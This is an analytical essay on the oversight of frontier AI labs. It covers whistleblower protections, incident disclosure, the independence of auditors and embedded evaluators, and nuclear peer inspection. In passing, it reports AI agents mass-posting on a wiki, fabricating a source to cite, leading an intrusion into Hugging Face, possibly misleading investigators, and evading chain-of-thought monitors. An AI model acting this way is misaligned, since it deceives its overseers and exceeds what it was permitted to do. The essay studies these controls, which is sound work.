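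Written answers can become a formality, like other safety paperwork. They can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit, so executives may write as little as possible and settle the real question in conversation. Written answers work best when they have to address the particular danger and someone outside the project reads them.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees take a safety concern to the compliance team, anonymously if they wish, through a hotline that the company opened in April 2024. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the right people have already considered the matter. The policy aims to ensure that decision makers have enough information, not to judge whether they decided correctly.

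The policy also commits OpenAI to less when an employee reports a safety concern than when they report misconduct such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it sets no deadlines and promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. A review with no deadline may be reasonable for a long scientific argument, but it does not help an engineer who thinks that night's run is dangerous.

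### What pilots get for reporting a mistake

Some of the most useful reports come from people admitting their own mistakes, which they seldom do if they will lose their jobs for it. NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also gives pilots and others some protection from punishment. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then remove anything that would identify the sender and add the report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the regulator or whoever else can fix it.

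The immunity is limited. A pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or a licence suspension by proving that he sent a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that he was unfit to fly. He must also have had no other violation in the previous five years. The regulator can still investigate using evidence from elsewhere and record the violation on his file. In return for the protection, his report lets the rest of aviation learn about the mistake.

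AI labs would need a different bargain, because their researchers have no licences to lose and mainly fear their employer. A second kind of programme, used at many American airlines, is a closer model. The airline, the regulator and usually the pilots' union review reports together, and the airline agrees not to punish honest mistakes. A lab could make the same promise to an engineer who admits she left a connection open.

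Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI labs than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can publish what happened without revealing who was flying. If a report describes how an unreleased model evaded its monitoring, perhaps three people could have written it, and their manager would know all of them. A system that combined reports from several labs would better hide who wrote them, but each lab would have to share sensitive details with outsiders.

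### OpenAI's new process for reporting incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI set up a process that covers the conduct of its models but not the mistakes of its staff. It did so after the public learned of an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

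On 16 September, OpenAI announced a process that lets any employee flag a case in which a model departed from its goals, instructions or safety limits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks in the process.

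| Track | Kind of incident | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require warning outsiders or a broader safety review | None |

OpenAI's earlier practice was much slower than these targets. One of the six incidents it published that day dated from October 2025. A model that couldn't find a source for its answer had uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite it. Nobody was hurt, and no law would have required a report. Publishing such cases lets other labs look for the same behaviour.

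The weakness is in the last row, because the most serious incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, would almost certainly go there and so have no deadline. A lab often needs time to warn victims and close a security hole, but it could commit to publishing a short notice within 12 days and the details later. The company's own leaders decide whether to publish, and OpenAI has not described any way for an employee who disagrees to appeal. The process also doesn't stop any work, so a model could keep running while staff prepare a report about it.

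### The dismissals of October 2026

Two weeks after OpenAI invited every employee to flag incidents, it dismissed three safety researchers. The events began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's security team came to suspect Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of being the source. Greenblatt denies this.

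Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July intrusion and that Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

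OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, by the company's account, each had broken its policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but says this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It has not disclosed what information it says they mishandled.

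The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending him a proposal that asked labs not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

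The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The January policy lists unauthorised communication channels among its examples of misconduct, which supports part of OpenAI's case. An employer has legal and personal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But if the three people's description is correct, those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would not give them a written account of what they had done.

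The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. If OpenAI had a good reason but keeps it secret, a colleague who wants to talk to METR still can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This account is second-hand and from an interested party, but fear is a reasonable response to an undisclosed rule. The three therefore asked OpenAI in their open letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

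OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so staff will look for actions that require it to give something up. They also remember earlier cases, such as that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. He says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

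### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier labs made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints. They asked for anonymous ways to report risks to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

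California's SB 53 grants part of this. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further in some respects.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| For what danger | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; breaches of federal law; security flaws that could let someone steal the technology |
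| Whom they may tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or a colleague in a similar safety role with power to investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or people inside the company with power to act |
| Outside evaluators | Not included | Not included |

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover a product engineer who comes across a danger by chance, because handling such risks isn't her job. The act's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, and an employee who reports a smaller danger is protected only if it involves a breach of the law.

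The law is fairly strong for the employees it does cover. If one of them sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

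Neither text would protect an employee for what she tells METR. In the October case, Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive might count as protected reports if he had reason to think that the designs he opposed posed a catastrophic risk, but his messages to Greenblatt would not. OpenAI's own policy has nearly the same limits. In it, the company promises not to retaliate against staff who report to government bodies, but doesn't mention evaluators. An employee may therefore have the least protection when she speaks to evaluators, the outsiders best able to understand her concerns.

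People who report a problem inside their company can also face retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. AIWI suggests that internal reporting may therefore increase the risk, but the figure alone can't show this, because it doesn't account for how many people report internally. If 97% of people who report problems do so internally, for example, and they make up 90% of retaliation cases, they face retaliation at a lower rate than the others.

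### Secrets that bear on safety

Labs have good reasons to restrict what their staff tell outsiders. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and foreign governments try to steal it. Leaks can also make AI more dangerous. After The Information's article on Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried that it might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A researcher who revealed a technique for building such models, to warn people about it, could help rivals copy it.

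But the warning may be about the design itself. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read its chain of thought will miss more, and an outsider can't fully assess that danger without knowing something about how the model works. Anthropic's rules for its embedded evaluators tell staff to share information with METR, but exclude several categories, including model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This is at least the kind of clear rule that the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for. But an Anthropic employee worried about an architecture would have to go to someone other than METR.

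An employee could take such a worry to internal auditors, who work for the company and would keep the secret inside it, which Schuett counts among their advantages. The employee could also take it to a government body with secure facilities. A lab could often let employees describe the danger to evaluators without revealing the technical details. An employee might be free to say that the monitor caught 90% of planted sabotage in the old model and only 60% in the new one, without explaining what had changed in the design. Those figures would be enough for an evaluator to ask for a closer look, but would give a competitor little to copy.

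## Whether outside evaluators and auditors make labs safer

An outside evaluator can discover that a lab's monitoring has got worse, and warn the public, only if the lab lets her investigate and publish. Labs now choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators may see and sometimes pay them. Factories, listed companies and car owners have dealt with auditors and inspectors on similar terms for decades, and researchers have found ways to check how honest the results were.

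### When a company chooses its auditor

Suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the work for eight more years. If it reports a serious fault, there is a 50% chance that the lab will hire someone else, so reporting the fault costs it $4 million on average. If it leaves the fault out, there is a 2% chance that the omission will be discovered and cost it $20 million, or $0.4 million on average. This incentive can matter even if nobody at the firm is corrupt, because auditors constantly judge whether a fault is serious or minor and can settle each doubtful case slightly in the client's favour.

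Concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors strict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of hiding its debts, and the scandal destroyed Andersen too.

A regulator could change the incentives in the example by having someone repeat a sample of the firm's tests. This might raise the chance of exposure from 2% to 30%, and leaving out the fault would then cost $6 million on average. The regulator could also have someone other than the lab choose the auditor, so that a harsh report would no longer put the contract at risk.

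### Random auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

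Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more truthful only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from using better auditors.

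The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment more widely.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeated measurements mattered most. It also dealt with chimney emissions, which are easy to measure. An engineer can take a second reading with the same instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for the chance that a model will deceive its developer. An auditor of an AI lab therefore has more room for judgement, and for leniency, than an auditor of emissions.

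Giving companies a wider choice of auditors may make audits more lenient. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private vehicle testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state restricted what stations could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract business. The study is observational, unlike the one in Gujarat, but its explanation is plausible and would apply more strongly to AI, because a garage that fails a car may lose one customer among thousands, while an evaluator that offends OpenAI may lose access to a large share of frontier models.

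### When more checkers add little safety

Hiring several evaluators may not protect against a lenient one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied close calls with nuclear weapons, explained why in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). The extra checkers may share a weakness with the existing ones, each checker may do less because it relies on the others, and the organisation may take bigger risks because it feels protected.

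Suppose one inspector working alone catches 80% of faults. Two inspectors who work independently and just as hard would together catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they would catch 75%, which is less than the one inspector caught alone.

Added safeguards can also create new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule was one such safeguard, and so were the outside tests that gave models a route to real targets in 2026.

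Shared weaknesses are a growing problem because auditors now use AI models to examine other AI models. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) adapt the beta factor, which engineers use for backup equipment. Here it is the share of a checker's misses that have the same cause as the misses of the system it checks. This share could be high if both models come from the same family, built by one company on the same foundation. A false document that fools one will tend to fool the other.

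The table applies their model to invented figures. It assumes that a lab's AI monitor misses 40% of dangerous actions, and that each AI auditor an outsider adds also misses 40%. A dangerous action escapes detection only if the monitor and all the auditors miss it.

| Auditors added | Escapes if 90% of same-family misses have a shared cause | Escapes if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| One from the lab's model family | 36% | 21% |
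| Ten from the lab's model family | 36% | 12% |
| One from another family | 16% | 16% |

If each auditor misses 40% of actions and 90% of those misses have a cause shared by its whole family, ten auditors from the same family still miss 36% of actions. Pairing one auditor with another from a different family cuts this to 16%. When only 30% of misses have a shared cause, the panel of ten does better than the pair. In general, adding one auditor from a different family works better than adding any number from the same family if the new auditor's miss rate is lower than the shared fraction of misses.

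In most of the settings that Ghanem and Al-Bander examine, the single outsider beats the large panel. But they assumed the inputs to this calculation, including a shared fraction of 90%, rather than measuring them on real models. They also accept that models with no components in common may still fail on the same hard cases, and cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven families were worth only about two independent opinions. A judge from a different family is therefore probably better than one from the same family, but by an unknown amount.

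One proposal is to grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor with no financial ties to a lab would still get a poor grade if it relied on the lab's own model to read records the lab could have changed.

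METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion had both of these weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A person who rereads a transcript doesn't share the model's faults, but there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, and three people could reread only a small part of them.

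### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, so they did not have the Gujarat auditors' financial conflict of interest. They did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's model for the analysis. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on the text, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response.

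The investigators worked from seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and repairs, whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model that had led the attack, but they spoke to nine researchers and could ask for more data.

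OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but the investigators ended up making three visits. On the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts on the last visit. If they had stopped after the original two days, they would have written about the incident without seeing most of the agents' reasoning.

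The evaluators' wish to be invited back may also have affected the report. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had considered the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They stood by their findings, and their motive was reasonable, since treating a cooperative lab harshly could leave the public knowing less next time. But the need for access puts the same kind of pressure on evaluators as a client's fee does, and they can refuse a fee far more easily than they can do without access.

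Outsiders have nevertheless found important faults. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to try out a closer arrangement, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

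In three weeks, two embedded evaluators, working inside OpenAI with access to its staff and systems, found holes in a safeguard the company was relying on. This is the best direct evidence that such evaluators can make a lab safer, but it is incomplete because METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. The public also knows little about the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier work, could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

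### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

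Both companies disputed this account in part. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports until the two sides had established a working relationship.

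Anthropic's distinction gives new evaluators the strongest reason to please the lab, because they haven't yet earned the freedom to publish without approval. If Anthropic decides when they get that freedom, a critical first report could delay it.

The choice of evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Even if Faculty's evaluators are scrupulous, their parent company earns money from the success of the models they examine. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict when it audited Enron while selling it other services.

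The labs have reason to fear losing secrets, since an evaluator who moves from one lab to another could carry valuable ideas. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having staff watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Such a bar would make evaluators less effective, because someone who has seen how two labs isolate their models can tell when one is unusually careless, and very few people have that experience. It would also leave each evaluator dependent on a single lab for access.

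More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking that outside evaluators have, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's own principles, published the same month, include time for a lab to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay protects users, as it does with software flaws, but without a deadline a lab could postpone an embarrassing report by not fixing the problem.

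### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the company had chosen four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the four would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

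| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently, before Apollo can publish it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
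| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI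 hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantial conversation.

This last rule defeats much of the purpose of embedding assessors in the company. An engineer whose manager has ignored a warning might tell an assessor in the canteen, but she is unlikely to if the company hears of it first, particularly after October's dismissals. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

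OpenAI also has the right to review each member of Transluce's team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over its scope, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Some screening is hard to avoid, because letting a foreign agent into a lab would make the world less safe. The agreement allows OpenAI to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and doesn't mention an evaluator's opinions. The safeguard would be stronger if someone other than OpenAI did the screening.

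The terms do contain some useful protections. Transluce is taking no payment and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors will have a source of information independent of OpenAI's executives. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's report merely because it is unfavourable.

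The right to disclose a refusal gives an evaluator some power, because a lab that blocks a request will have to explain why. But readers can't tell whether the lab refused in order to protect a trade secret or to hide a danger. That uncertainty is greatest for models that never leave the lab. Under Transluce's terms, the public would learn nothing about its tests of a prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

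Apollo has already used its right. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned for six people to spend four months on four questions, including how models behave during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definite answer with such limited access.

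Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's than an auditor's. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and correct faults in its models, which may do as much for safety as a critical report would. But they will be examining training they have helped to repair. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

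thezvi points out a more serious gap: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All four examine models or the tests and monitors around them. Even an excellent study of a model's motives would not have revealed the poor communication at OpenAI that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. If accidents come mainly from the lab's own organisation, these assessors are mostly examining the wrong things.

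A court may see internal records that outside evaluators and auditors can't. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of 80 incidents of "loss of control" and of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. In a lawsuit like this, the state can ask a judge to make the company hand over internal messages, including those about why it restarted its tests in July. But the state can use this power only after something has gone wrong.

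### How much confidence an audit deserves

An evaluator with six weeks and access to a few models can conclude less than one who can read every internal record, but newspaper readers may see only that a lab "passed" an outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about one particular system.
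- Level 2 gives them more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can judge its risks as a whole.
- Level 3 leaves still fewer assumptions unchecked and covers more of the company's systems and decisions.
- Level 4 lets auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a lab claims that its test agents have no internet access. At Level 1, auditors might read a description of the isolated environment and try to break out of a copy of it. At Level 2, they might also inspect the real network settings and ask the staff who responded to the last alert. At Level 4, they would need records the lab could not have forged, perhaps from tamper-resistant hardware.

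The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The November agreements seem closest to Level 1, although their access to training records goes further in places. None of them covers the company's decisions as a whole, as Level 2 would.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. They therefore propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with automated checks of whatever changes daily. Conditions at a lab can change quickly. In July, OpenAI took about two days to replace a service that thousands of agents used, so an audit of the old service could have been out of date by the end of the week.

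To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a lab to shop around for an accommodating auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would probably get more work if labs adopted its proposals. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing it recommends, but not about its warnings on conflicts of interest, because acting on them would restrict those organisations too.

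It also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to inspect accounting firms and punish poor work. The board makes it more likely that someone will catch a lenient auditor, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient because the companies they audit choose and pay them.

### Laws that require audits

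A lab can end a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring independent audits every year from 2028 under SB 315. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has proposed copying SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law and then barring states from making their own rules. Every frontier lab in the country could then face an audit requirement. But if Congress weakened that requirement while passing the law, no state could restore it.

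California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries and damage, which would give labs a strong reason to seek certification. The scheme could also recreate the problem of New York's testing stations, because several bodies might compete to certify developers, and the people at risk from a bad model would have no say in which body a developer chose. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax body, but would first have to discover that it was lax, perhaps only after a serious accident.

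AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by enrolled auditors. This would help labs that receive careless work and whistleblowers inside auditing firms. It would do less to expose lenient audits, since a lab has no reason to complain about leniency.

None of these laws and bills copies the full arrangement from Gujarat, although much of it could work for AI. Labs above a certain size would pay into a common pool, and a public body would draw an auditor for each of them from a list of vetted organisations. A second team would then repeat a sample of the tests. Labs can save an exact copy of a model, so the second team could examine the same system as the first, whereas an engineer who retests a chimney can't measure the same smoke.

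The main obstacle to assigning auditors at random is that there are too few of them. With five labs and only four qualified organisations, some of which already work for one of the labs, the public body would have few to choose from. A lab would also have to open its most valuable secrets to people it had not chosen, so the public body would need to screen auditors as strictly as the lab does now. Gujarat's factories cut their emissions because a regulator could punish them for what the auditors reported. Even if Illinois required every audit to be honest, labs might change their behaviour little unless somebody had the authority to act on a bad result.

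## Whether rival labs can oversee one another

Many of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier lab work for its competitors. They have trained similar models and know which safeguards tend to fail, while most outside evaluators must learn this from the lab they are examining. Rivals also have a stake in the result, because a disaster at one lab would harm all of them and could turn the public against the whole industry.

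But a competitor could use an inspection to copy a lab's methods, or exaggerate a fault to delay a launch. It could also be too lenient, because with only five or six labs, one that writes a harsh report can expect a harsh report in return, and both may prefer to find little wrong. Precautions against exaggeration can encourage leniency, and vice versa. For example, if reports stay private, an inspector gains less by exaggerating because it can't use the report to win over customers, but nobody outside will notice if it is too lenient.

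### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

American nuclear operators chose privacy. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening, but the reactor was running at low power and they caught the problem in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the crew had never received a clear warning about the Ohio incident.

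In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced people on loan from other operators, who watch the staff at work and compare their work with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the rating confidential.

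The chief executives, however, see one another's results. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a meeting at which INPO's president showed them every company's ratings by name. An executive whose plant had done badly faced colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their plants too. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew how his company's two reactors in Michigan were doing, but was less clear about two of its coal units.

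Embarrassment alone did not always work. By Rees's account, INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and made sure its directors knew. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. INPO's criticism had much more force once the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

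Insurance provides another sanction. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this cover. The operators own the insurer, which reportedly considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Outsiders can't easily check how much a bad rating affects premiums, because the ratings are secret.

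American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the operators, the regulator and INPO together. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme to compare them with. INPO can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had taken years to develop, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

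Critics also object to how INPO is run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's board as 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member companies. Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, calls INPO a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and controlled by large utilities that don't welcome new competitors. But INPO has since admitted at least one newcomer, TerraPower, which in July 2026 became the first developer of advanced reactors to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

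Secrecy is also a problem for the regulator, which may come to rely on inspection reports that the public can't read. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO, Congress's auditing office, to review the regulator's relationship with INPO. One of them was Ed Markey, who now wants an independent board to investigate AI incidents. According to GAO (1991), the two members wrote that INPO's evaluations could be useful to the regulator if used properly.

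### Paying for someone else's accident

American law also gives nuclear operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance covers the first $500 million of the public's losses from an accident. The operators of all large reactors then cover the rest, whoever caused the accident, paying an equal amount for each reactor, up to about $158 million. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, in annual instalments (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the premiums could raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that the claims may exceed this, operators can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more help.

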